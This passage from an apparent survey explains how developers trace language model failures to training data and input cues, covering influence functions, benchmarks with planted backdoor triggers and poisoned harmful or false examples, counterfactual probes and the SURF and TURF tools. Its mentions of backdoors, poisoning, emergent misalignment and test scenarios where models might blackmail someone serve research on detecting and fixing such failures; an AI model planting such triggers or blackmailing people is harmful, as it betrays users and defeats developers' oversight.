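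Other measures summarise the whole ranking as an area under a curve (AUC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen planted example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each rank where a planted example appears, and guessing scores about the planted share, here 0.01. The two can differ greatly when planted examples are rare. Suppose a tool ranks 90 clean examples first, then all 10 planted ones, then the other 900 clean ones. A developer who reads the first 90 examples finds no planted ones, yet the tool has a high AUROC of 0.91 (900/990). Its AUPRC is only 0.06.

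### From failure in 2024 to near-perfect scores

The best-known negative result comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, the 2024 study discussed above. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on 20 harmful instruction-response pairs mixed with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones. Even with 230 harmless pairs, fine-tuning raised Llama-2's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0.24% to 90%. For each harmful response, they then checked whether the top-ranked training example was one of the 20 harmful pairs.

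| Method (Llama-2-7B) | 50% harmful | 25% harmful | 8% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient products, no Hessian | 95.0% | 29.2% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA, an iterative Hessian method | 95.0% | 40.8% | 0.3% |
| DataInf, a faster Hessian approximation | 92.5% | 52.5% | 7.3% |
| RepSim | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% |

RepSim uses no gradients. It compares the model's internal representations of two texts and ranks the most similar training examples first. It did less well than the table suggests. In the 8% condition, its top 20 contained only 51% of the harmful examples for Llama-2 and 16% for Mistral. It reliably found one harmful example, but a developer who wanted to delete all of them would still have had most left to find, at least on Mistral.

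Random guessing would be right 8% of the time in the last column, so two of the influence methods did far worse than chance. A likely reason is that short responses tend to have larger gradients than long ones, as largely the same group found a year later in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Short harmless examples can therefore fill the top of a ranking regardless of their content. In a similar test on Llama-2, normalising the gradients raised TracIn's precision at 10 from 0.035 to 0.635.

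That paper also introduced *representation gradient tracing* (RepT). RepT works with the model's internal representations instead of its parameters. From one layer it takes the representation at the last token of the prompt, which roughly summarises the request. It adds the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, which indicates how that representation would have to shift to make the response more likely. The two vectors joined together form a signature $h(z)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two signatures:

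$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\cos\big(h(z),h(z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

Li and colleagues planted three kinds of data. The first was the set of 250 harmful examples among 5,000 described above. In the second, a *backdoor*, 5% of 5,000 instructions began with "TY" and had responses with an altered sentiment. The third was a set of 100 false statements among 1,000 examples, such as that the symbol for silver is Na. The table gives precision at 100 on Llama-2-7B. LESS, the strongest gradient method on the harmful data, compares gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser.

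| Planted data | Guessing | Influence function | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.425 | 0.996 |
| Backdoor | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.999 |
| False facts about silver | 0.10 | 0.347 | 0.177 | 0.939 |

RepT took 22 minutes on the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for the influence function, and its precision on harmful data was still 0.985 with 70 billion parameters. It therefore overcomes many of the problems from 2024. But in all three tests, the training examples most similar to the failure were also the ones that had caused it, so a tool that only finds similar text would score close to 1, as would one that finds causes.

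### Harmless examples that look like the cause

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, separates the two possibilities by adding look-alikes. One of its tasks hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A harder version also includes unsafe requests that are refused. These resemble the planted examples in topic and style but teach the model the opposite behaviour. The AUPRC figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, except in the last two rows. Those rows are for classifiers trained to recognise unsafe text, which don't use the fine-tuned model.

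| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Every attribution method's score dropped sharply. EK-FAC, which was too computationally demanding to run on the 8-billion-parameter model, fell from 0.609 to 0.334 on a 1-billion-parameter model. Many of the examples the methods ranked highest were refusals, so a developer who deleted them would remove the data that made the model safer. RepT came out after this benchmark. The gradient half of its signature should help, because a refusal and a compliant answer begin differently, but RepT's own tests did not add look-alikes of this kind.

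The two classifiers hardly changed, so they are the better tools for finding unsafe text. But they work because someone already knew what to look for and trained a model to recognise it, which a developer who has not yet guessed the cue cannot do.

Word overlap can mislead a test in a similar way. A sentence that supports a fact usually shares words with the question about it, so BM25, a standard keyword search, did well on earlier benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting sentences with wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, and trained models on the altered facts. After this change, gradient similarity had a recall at 50 of 0.49 on the smallest model, against 0.38 for RepSim and 0.31 for BM25. They conclude that attribution consistently beats the simple baselines, but their results for the 8-billion-parameter model don't support this. On that model, RepSim equalled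 gradient similarity at 0.63 and beat LESS, which scored 0.49, while the gradient dot product scored 0.23, below BM25.

DATE-LM also compares attribution methods with random selection. Each method selected the examples from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set that seemed most useful for one of three benchmarks, and Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the selection. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, random selections averaged 60.2%, LESS 60.0% and gradient similarity 58.4%. Neither gradient method beat random selection on the other two benchmarks, although both used about eleven times as much compute. A weighted version of RepSim beat random selection on two of the three benchmarks. These results are only indirect evidence about targeted retraining, because the task was to improve a broad skill rather than repair a diagnosed failure.

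### Checking the answer key by retraining

When researchers plant a cause, they can easily confirm that the planted examples are responsible by training a model without them and checking that it behaves normally. With naturally occurring data, they often just assume that the examples with the relevant property are the influential ones. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption before relying on it. They trained one model on a full pretraining corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence that had a given property removed. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highest for those items.

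The models were small GPT-2-type models trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were grammatical, and each test item paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". At the two largest corpus sizes, removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy to chance or below for three of the four grammatical properties. The fifth property was whether a sentence mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland.

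For the largest corpus, precision at 10 depended heavily on the property. The best influence method reached 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", about 50% for certain questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30% for reflexives like "himself". For facts, it reached 35% on a general corpus and 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 found reflexives perfectly, because the word itself identifies them, and equalled the best influence method on the questions, but did worse on everything else. Among the influence methods, K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, was the most consistent, and gradient similarity without curvature correction was the weakest.

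Most of the misses were loosely related to the test item. For "himself", a high-ranking sentence might resemble "The boy hurt his knee". For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. So the kind of normalisation that fixed TracIn's poor results in the harmful-data test can itself introduce a bias towards short texts.

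These loosely related sentences may not be errors. In the grammar tests, the second model had also seen such sentences and still failed, so they were not sufficient on their own, but they may have contributed. In a concurrent study that Sindlinger and colleagues cite, Dai and colleagues tested 15 constructions and found that accuracy fell more when they removed the most influential sentences that lacked the construction than when they removed the same number at random. Some of the apparent misses are probably real causes, in which case precision at 10 understates how well the tools work.

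Tests that use facts have another problem, which is that the source of a correct answer is not always known. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned both names in a fact, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common. On Wikipedia, this lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and only 261 of those were lost after the removal. The rest must have come from other sentences or lucky guesses, and an attribution test can't include them because nobody knows which.

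These rankings used the difference between a sentence's influence on the correct version and its influence on the incorrect one. For reflexives and words like "anymore", ranking by influence on the correct version alone was not enough. A developer diagnosing a failure should therefore compare the unwanted output with the one the model should have given, which helps cancel out what the two have in common. However, Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed and trained models far smaller than current ones.

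### When two tools disagree

A developer without an answer key might run a second tool and look for agreement. As described above, Schoenegger and Roth found that methods using different kinds of information rank training examples very differently. In a more lenient comparison, they used one method's scores to predict which of two random training examples another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one used word overlap and the other used a separate text-embedding model.

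This comparison can give high accuracy even when two tools put opposite examples at the top of their lists. Schoenegger and Roth fit a separate predictor for each test input, and this predictor can learn that the second tool's order is the reverse of the first's. This may partly explain why Hessian-based scores and plain gradient products did well on the comparison although their rankings were almost uncorrelated on average.

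Two accurate tools can disagree because they measure different effects. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier of clothing images simple enough that the effects of reweighting examples could be calculated exactly, which rules out approximation error. The rankings still changed with the measure of the model's behaviour, such as when the raw score for a class replaced the loss. An example that raises the scores of all classes equally has a large effect on the raw score but none on the loss. Rankings based on a single extra training step were also nearly uncorrelated with those based on the inverse Hessian, which describes the effect once the model has settled at a new minimum.

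Li and colleagues now report that measures chosen to match a behaviour find relevant examples that the default loss misses. This partly revises their 2024 conclusion, because some of the failures they then attributed to influence functions may have come from using the loss on one response to represent a broader behaviour.

Someone relying on one tool first needs a measure of behaviour that captures the failure, and a tool that estimates the effect of a change similar to the planned fix. Agreement between two gradient methods adds little confidence, because they share their main source of information and probably some of their errors. If a gradient method and a keyword search list different training examples, neither list is a reason to discard the other. A better way to choose between them is to delete each group of examples separately, retrain, and compare the results.

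### Explanations that highlight part of the input

A ranking of training examples doesn't identify the feature that the model learned from them. *Feature attribution* methods look for that feature by scoring how much each part of an input, such as each pixel, affected the output. The main planted-cause tests of these methods are older and use image classifiers.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The classifier labelled empty backgrounds as "bird" or "dog" with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background. Most of the attribution methods tested highlighted mainly background pixels. But when 54 people used three of the methods to judge whether a model was fit for sale, they were unsure about this one. On a scale from 1 (definitely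 not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating with two of the methods was 2 for this model and 4 for a sound one. With the third, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Feature attribution was also little help in detecting wrong labels, because the highlighted regions for a training image looked much alike whether the model had learned it with the right label or the wrong one.

In that experiment the cue filled the whole background, and the researchers knew where to look. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't suspect the cue. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photos. When an image contained the tag or the stripes, feature attribution usually highlighted them. It often did this even for models that ignored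 them, so a highlighted tag was not good evidence that the model used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. On images without the cue, the explanations gave no clear sign that anything was wrong, since a map of an image can't highlight a tag that isn't there. A developer investigating actual failures is in a better position, because the failing inputs usually contain the cue.

The 2022 study also had 200 people rate dog classifiers on the same scale. It included TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, and a list of influential training images identified by an influence function. The table gives median ratings.

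| Explanation | Sound model, cues not mentioned | Faulty model, cues not mentioned | Sound model, cues mentioned | Faulty model, cues mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (feature attribution) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence function | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning about possible cues rejected the faulty model. With the influence function, people were no more sceptical of the faulty model than of the sound one. The influence function could still provide evidence to someone who knew what to check, because the training images it ranked highest for a test image with the cue contained the cue more often when the model relied on that cue.

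*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, against the general pessimism, that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. More recent methods try to depend less on a person noticing something in a picture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to a model, and tests statistically whether the rankings differ between models across a whole dataset. This should work better for cues that stay in one place, such as a tag in the corner of an X-ray, than for cues that move around.

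*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) studies classifiers that take both an image and a text, and measures how much each contributes to a prediction. When a cue was planted in one of the two, its method flagged every case with an image cue and 73.8% of those with a text cue, with no false alarms. That is a marked improvement on the false alarms of 2022, but the test sets had only 10 or 15 inputs per group. The method also starts by identifying only the image or the text, and needs a further step to try to locate the cue.

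For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) takes candidate cues and checks the training examples where the cue is present but the label contradicts it. In the bird dataset, these would be landbirds on water. If the model calls them waterbirds significantly more often than it does when the cue is absent, UNMASK runs a counterfactual test on the cue. The developer gets a list of cues to consider and doesn't have to guess one from a heat map. The method could miss a cue if the model has memorised the exceptions, as the networks of Sagawa and colleagues did, because such a model classifies those training examples correctly and makes the errors only on new ones.

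### Planted causes and real ones

Most planted causes are concentrated and distinctive. All the backdoor examples begin with the same two letters, and the harmful examples have little in common with the harmless ones. The planted examples also make up between 1% and 50% of a small dataset, whereas the invention questions that Murray and colleagues traced made up a far smaller share of Tülu 3's data.

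Results from the planted tests suggest that accuracy can depend on how common and how varied the planted cause is. The accuracy of influence methods fell from 95% to almost zero as the harmful share of the data fell from 50% to 8%. When Li and colleagues planted five different backdoor triggers instead of one, DataInf's accuracy on Llama-2 fell from 73% to 26%, though RepSim's stayed at 100%. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses maps to highlight the parts of training images that influenced a prediction. These maps located a planted patch more accurately as the patch became more common in training.

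A test may not have a complete answer key when the cause is diffuse. Tülu 3 produced unrequested code partly because its training data included coding examples containing "elucidate", and partly because it had few ordinary answers to questions containing the word. A tool that ranked all the coding examples first would still not show the developer that ordinary answers were scarce.

Tools based on similarity also have trouble when the cause doesn't resemble its effect. For example, in emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on data as narrow as insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. A developer who suspects a diffuse cause could test a tool on a closer imitation of it before relying on the tool's list for the real failure. The test could spread a mild version of the cue over many topics and add harmless examples that share its style.

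## Changing one feature at a time: counterfactual probing

A developer who has found a suspicious group of training examples still has to guess which feature the model learned from them. A *counterfactual probe* tests such a guess by changing one feature of an input, or of the model's internal state, and measuring how the behaviour changes. Probes that edit only the input don't require access to the training data or the parameters, so they also work on commercial models that outsiders can only query.

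### The effect of a cue

Let $B(x)$ measure the behaviour on an input $x$, for instance the probability that a classifier answers "waterbird". Let $x_1$ and $x_0$ be two versions of the same input, one with the cue and one without it, and otherwise identical. The effect of the cue is the average difference over many inputs:

$$\text{effect}=\mathbb{E}\big[B(x_1)-B(x_0)\big]$$

Statisticians call this an *average treatment effect*. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) applies it to reward models, where $B$ is the reward a response receives.

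Editing the cue is necessary because comparing inputs that happen to contain it with inputs that don't can show a difference the cue didn't cause. Suppose a classifier labels the 200 bird photos by looking only at the bird, and is always right. It answers "waterbird" on 95% of the photos with water and 5% of those with land, a difference of 90 percentage points. But swapping the backgrounds would change none of its answers, so the background has no effect on them.

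The size of an effect also depends on which inputs the average covers. Reber and colleagues distinguish removing a feature from responses that have it from adding it to responses that lack it, and the two can give quite different results. A developer can test whether a cue explains the failures already observed by removing it from the failing inputs. Adding it to ordinary inputs shows how many new failures it could cause.

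### Minimal pairs and contrast sets

A *minimal pair*, a term borrowed from linguistics, is two inputs that differ in one feature. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function's arithmetic doesn't do what those parameter names suggest, and in 26 of 30 responses the model misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the error in 1 of 30 responses. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

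In that pair the cue changes and the right answer stays the same, so a sound model's answer should stay the same too. One can also do the reverse, and change the right answer while leaving most of the input alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, call a group of such edits around one test example a *contrast set*. If $d$ measures how different two inputs are and $y'$ is the right answer to $x'$, a contrast set for $x$ is a sample from

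$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x')<\epsilon\}$$

usually with $y'$ different from the original answer. In practice nobody calculates $d$. Experts on each dataset judge what counts as a small edit, and they write the edits without looking at a model's answers, so that the set doesn't reflect one model's peculiarities. Most edits took them between one and three minutes.

Gardner and colleagues did this for ten language datasets and tested each with a model that was among the best at the time. *Consistency* is the share of sets in which the model gets every version right, including the original.

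| Task | Original test | Contrast sets | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Is a sentence true of two pictures? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need arithmetic on a text | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| What does a phrase in a sentence refer to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is more revealing than accuracy. A model that ignores the edited words gives the same answer to both members of a pair, so it gets exactly one right. Its consistency is zero, but its accuracy is 50%, which may look like partial understanding.

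The last row concerns pairs such as "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". The phrase beginning with "with" modifies "talks" in the first sentence and "demanded" in the second. Random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, and the model did worse. Gardner and colleagues infer that its answers depended largely on the words "demanded talks with" and little on what followed. The edited examples weren't much harder for people. Human accuracy fell from 94.3% to 93.9% on the film reviews, and by between 1 and 7 points on the three other datasets where the researchers measured it.

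Passing such a test proves less than failing it, because no set of edits covers every input near the original. Failing it shows that the model ignores something that should matter, but doesn't show which cue the model relies on instead. To identify that cue, the developer needs pairs like the one with the renamed parameters.

### Edits that change more than the cue

The definition of an effect requires everything except the cue to stay fixed, but real edits usually change other features too. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite responses so that only one feature changed, and found that it nearly always corrected spelling mistakes as well. To see how much this matters, they took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward. One misspelt review that began with a vowel received a reward of −7.6, and its rewritten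 version, which began with a consonant, received −5.6. The 2-point difference comes from correcting the typing errors, but the comparison makes it look like the effect of the initial vowel.

Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o turned the consonant version back into one that began with a vowel, and this also received a reward of −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the correct effect of zero. The method works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and if they add to the reward independently of the cue. When Reber and colleagues applied it to leading reward models, the apparent preference for long responses shrank considerably. One of these models had been built to remove another's bias towards length, and it reduced that bias by less than the uncorrected comparison suggested.

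Even a clean edit can mislead, because language models react to almost any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence of each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, so the first result alone is weak evidence of gender bias. They propose comparing every targeted edit with paraphrases that alter a similar share of the tokens. They then reanalysed an earlier study, which had found that language models' medical decisions depended on patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant.

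However, equal rates of change don't prove that the cue has no effect. A cue tends to push answers in one direction, while paraphrases push them in various directions. Counting changed answers also misses shifts too small to change the answer, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing probabilities and, if the cue is suspected of pushing answers in a particular direction, testing for a shift in that direction. With these methods they found a small but clear gender bias in how a model guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

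Sometimes the edits show that wording matters but not which feature of the wording is responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 tends to deny correct sums, and Murray and colleagues asked it about one sum in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it accurate that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is (2+5)=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Writing the 2 as "2.0" made no difference, but writing the 5 as "5.0" nearly eliminated the error. Murray and colleagues could find no clear pattern. These comparisons are good evidence that the model depends on the wording, but a developer could not use them to decide what kind of training data to add.

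An artificial edit can also make a cause look weaker than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports experiments that replaced sentences in the reasoning some models write before they act, in scenarios where the model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten replacements had little effect on what the model did, because it often ignored them or soon overrode them. Replacements the model had generated itself at the same point in the text fitted in better and had larger effects. If an edit changes nothing, the developer should check that it reads naturally before dismissing the suspected cause.

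### Reading and erasing features inside the network

A *linear probe* is a classifier trained to detect a feature from a layer's *activations*, the numbers that represent an input in that layer. It computes a weighted sum $w\cdot h+b$ of the activations $h$ and predicts that the feature is present if the sum is positive. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the activations contain information about the feature.

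It does not follow that the model uses this information. A bird classifier's activations might record the background in detail even if its later layers ignore it. In *amnesic probing*, researchers erase the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, begin with a linear probe and remove the part of the activations that it reads:

$$h'=h-\frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

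Now $w\cdot h'$ is zero for every input, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart. The same information may remain in other directions, so the method trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words in a sentence. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages.

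| Feature | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common class | Word prediction, intact | Feature erased | Random directions erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 11.4 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

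The probe could detect where phrases start, but erasing that information did not reduce accuracy. When BERT had to predict hidden words, which is closer to how it was trained, accuracy fell by less than a point. Across the six features that Elazar and colleagues studied, the probe's accuracy was unrelated to how much the feature mattered. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so finding no effect at one layer doesn't rule out that the model depends on the feature at another.

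The last row has the same problem as GPT-4o's spelling corrections. Erasing grammatical roles meant removing 738 of the 768 available directions, and removing that many at random is almost as destructive. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three features. For two of them, erasing random directions did more damage than erasing the feature, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT used either feature.

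They also tried a gentler method, mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, the one from the average activation of all other classes to the average of that class. With grammatical roles erased, BERT still predicted 79.5% of words, compared with 94.0% after the random control. This is much better evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles. For the 12 parts of speech, the drop was 7 points, compared with 21 for the original method in the same study. Part of speech does matter, but much of the 21-point drop probably came from other information that the original method erased along with it.

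Linear probes need labelled examples of a feature that somebody already suspects. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for features without labels. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i$$

in which only a few of the amounts $a_i$ are above zero for any one input. Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature, and a language model can describe it by reading the texts on which it is most active.

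Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such descriptions help predict the effect of an edit. They gave a language model a conversation and a claim, such as that renaming the parameters would change the answer, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In one condition, the predictor could also consult a sparse autoencoder up to five times. Its predictions were no better than when it read the conversation alone. Two newer tools that describe activations in words did not improve predictions either. This held for predictors from three developers. All three tools had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours, which is another reason to be cautious about results from planted causes.

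The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a connection between them. For one of the newer tools, the output included the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims where the feature did cause the behaviour. The test limited the tools to reading activations, because a predictor allowed to change them could have approximated the experiment itself. The test is therefore evidence against treating a readable feature as the cause, but not against erasing a feature, which a developer who has the model can do directly.

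### Scoring the input behind a wrong answer

Instead of testing suspected features one by one, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, score all the tokens of the input together. For each failure, they find the first wrong token in the response and another token that would have put the model back on course. The model gives every possible next token a score, or *logit*, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. The quantity to explain is the difference

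$$\Delta\ell=\ell(\text{wrong token})-\ell(\text{better token})$$

Their method passes this difference back through the layers. It scores each activation as roughly its value times the gradient of $\Delta\ell$ with respect to it, then adds these scores up to score each input token. As in the rankings by Sindlinger and colleagues, taking the difference cancels out what the two options share.

In one case, Qwen3-0.6B was asked to write a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without using commas. It began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then added a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction had not made the comma less likely, whereas it clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B.

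Tan and colleagues tried the method on failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. They found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17.0% of failures on agent tasks, 19.6% on coding, 20.8% on following instructions and 40.7% on mathematics. In most of the remaining cases, no single replacement token led to a correct answer. That requirement was strict, and in a check on 12 failures, other plausible pairs gave largely the same top-scoring tokens.

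The input scores explained most of the failures that had a suitable pair on every benchmark except mathematics. On the three benchmarks for which the paper gives a combined count, they explained 34 of 57. A more detailed map of how the scores flowed between layers explained some of the rest, but many mathematical errors remained unexplained. When failures without a suitable pair are included, the input scores explained at most about a fifth of all failures outside mathematics.

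Deciding what counted as an explanation also took judgement. Two people who classified the results independently agreed at first on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing their criteria, they agreed on 88% of a set of coding failures. A less subjective check was to mask the highest-scoring tokens, which is itself a counterfactual probe. In all 60 failures tested, the model stopped preferring the wrong token, after 1.7 masked tokens on average. A simple gradient method needed 3.7 tokens and failed in a few cases. However, Tan and colleagues compared these methods only with one another. The results of Yang and colleagues suggest that masking random tokens would be a useful baseline.

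The most common pattern was too little weight on relevant tokens, as with "commas", rather than too much on irrelevant ones. In such cases the model is underweighting an instruction, and there may be no unwanted cue to remove. The better remedy may be training examples in which following that instruction matters.

### SURF: searching for cues that nobody suspects

A developer may not know which failures to investigate, so Karvonen and colleagues automate the whole process in a system called CHIVE. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of many real user prompts. A second language model picks out unexpected behaviour, then tests 5 to 15 edits to isolate the cause. An investigation typically costs one or two dollars. The example with the renamed parameters came from CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable, because many of the written explanations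 are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

SURF, from Murray and colleagues, looks for a type of failure that the developer describes in scoring rules, for example that the model should not contradict a user who is right. SURF also needs a list of *attributes*, short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues had a language model extract these from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data.

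The search begins by drawing up to five attributes at random and having a language model write a prompt that fits them all. It does this about 360 times per round. The model under test answers every prompt, and another language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rules. The highest-scoring cases go into a store. Each attribute $a$ then gets a weight equal to the total score of the stored cases that used it,

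$$w(a)=\sum_{j} s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j]$$

where $s_j$ is the score of case $j$ and $A_j$ is its set of attributes. In the next round, attributes with more weight are more likely to be drawn. For example, suppose the store holds a formally worded prompt about cooking with a score of 90, a formally worded one in Russian with 80, and one about cars with 20. Formal wording has a weight of 170 out of a total of 360, so the next draw selects it 47% of the time. The search usually settles down after 5 to 15 rounds, and Murray and colleagues ran about 15 searches in parallel because each tends to find a different kind of prompt.

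The weights are correlations, so an attribute can gain weight by appearing alongside the one that matters. In the example, cooking gets a weight of 90 even if it has no effect. A developer still needs a minimal pair to tell which attribute matters.

In the search for unwarranted contradictions, 85% of the final prompts made Tülu 3 break the rules, compared with 52% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. Because the search was designed to find failures, these rates don't estimate how often users would see them. When Murray and colleagues rephrased each of the top prompts 20 times, the failure rate fell only slightly. But failures became much rarer when they tested Claude models with the long instructions that Anthropic publishes for its own chat product. Probes on isolated prompts may therefore overstate how strongly a cue affects the finished product.

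### TURF: from a failing response to the training data

Murray and colleagues' other tool, TURF, tries to trace a failure to a pattern in the fine-tuning data. First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of each training example's query and ten of its response. TURF converts these into vectors, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together, and sorts the query descriptions into 25,000 clusters. For example, "informal tone" and "casual register" end up in the same cluster.

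A language model describes the failing response in ten phrases without seeing the scoring rules. Murray and colleagues hide the rules because a model given them tends to write "didn't follow instructions", which is true but useless for a search. Another model, which sees the rules, selects the three phrases most responsible for the failure. For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data. It then counts how often each cluster occurs among the queries that accompanied those responses. The suspected cue is the feature of the failing query whose cluster has the highest count.

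For Tülu 3's unrequested code, the phrase was "The response provides extensive code examples", and formal, elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000. In another case, the model claimed that Ai2, its own developer, had made other companies' language models. There, questions about who created an AI model had a count of only 212. Even a fairly low count like this can be a strong lead, because the whole dataset of 940,000 examples contains just 220 prompts about the model's identity.

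A high count can also be a weak lead, because it shows how often a feature accompanies the behaviour without correcting for how common the feature is in the whole dataset. A feature that most queries share would score highly for any behaviour. The developer can correct for this by checking how often queries with the feature produce other kinds of response. TURF also relies on similarity between responses, as do some of the attribution methods that look-alike examples misled. It searches only the supervised fine-tuning data, so it would not find a cause in pretraining or in a reward.

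### Testing the suspected cues on Tülu 3

Murray and colleagues checked two suspected cues by editing test questions. One came from a mathematics dataset that accounts for 6.8% of Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. In that dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics data, and 65% of the responses use sympy, a Python module for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so it has to make up the output of any sympy code it writes.

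The researchers took mathematics questions from another source and added LaTeX markup without changing the content. The model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented outputs were often wrong. The habit had persisted through a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

The other suspected cue was a page layout. Tülu 3's data includes exercises in extracting information from a text, with one-word answers and headings such as "Context:". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests, into this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average and were often a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%.

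On its own, that fall could mean that the new layout makes the questions harder for any model. Murray and colleagues therefore gave both versions to Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer with different training data. Its response length and accuracy changed little. If $A$ is accuracy on the original questions and $A'$ on the reformatted ones, the relevant quantity is

$$(A'_{\text{Tülu}}-A_{\text{Tülu}})-(A'_{\text{Qwen}}-A_{\text{Qwen}})$$

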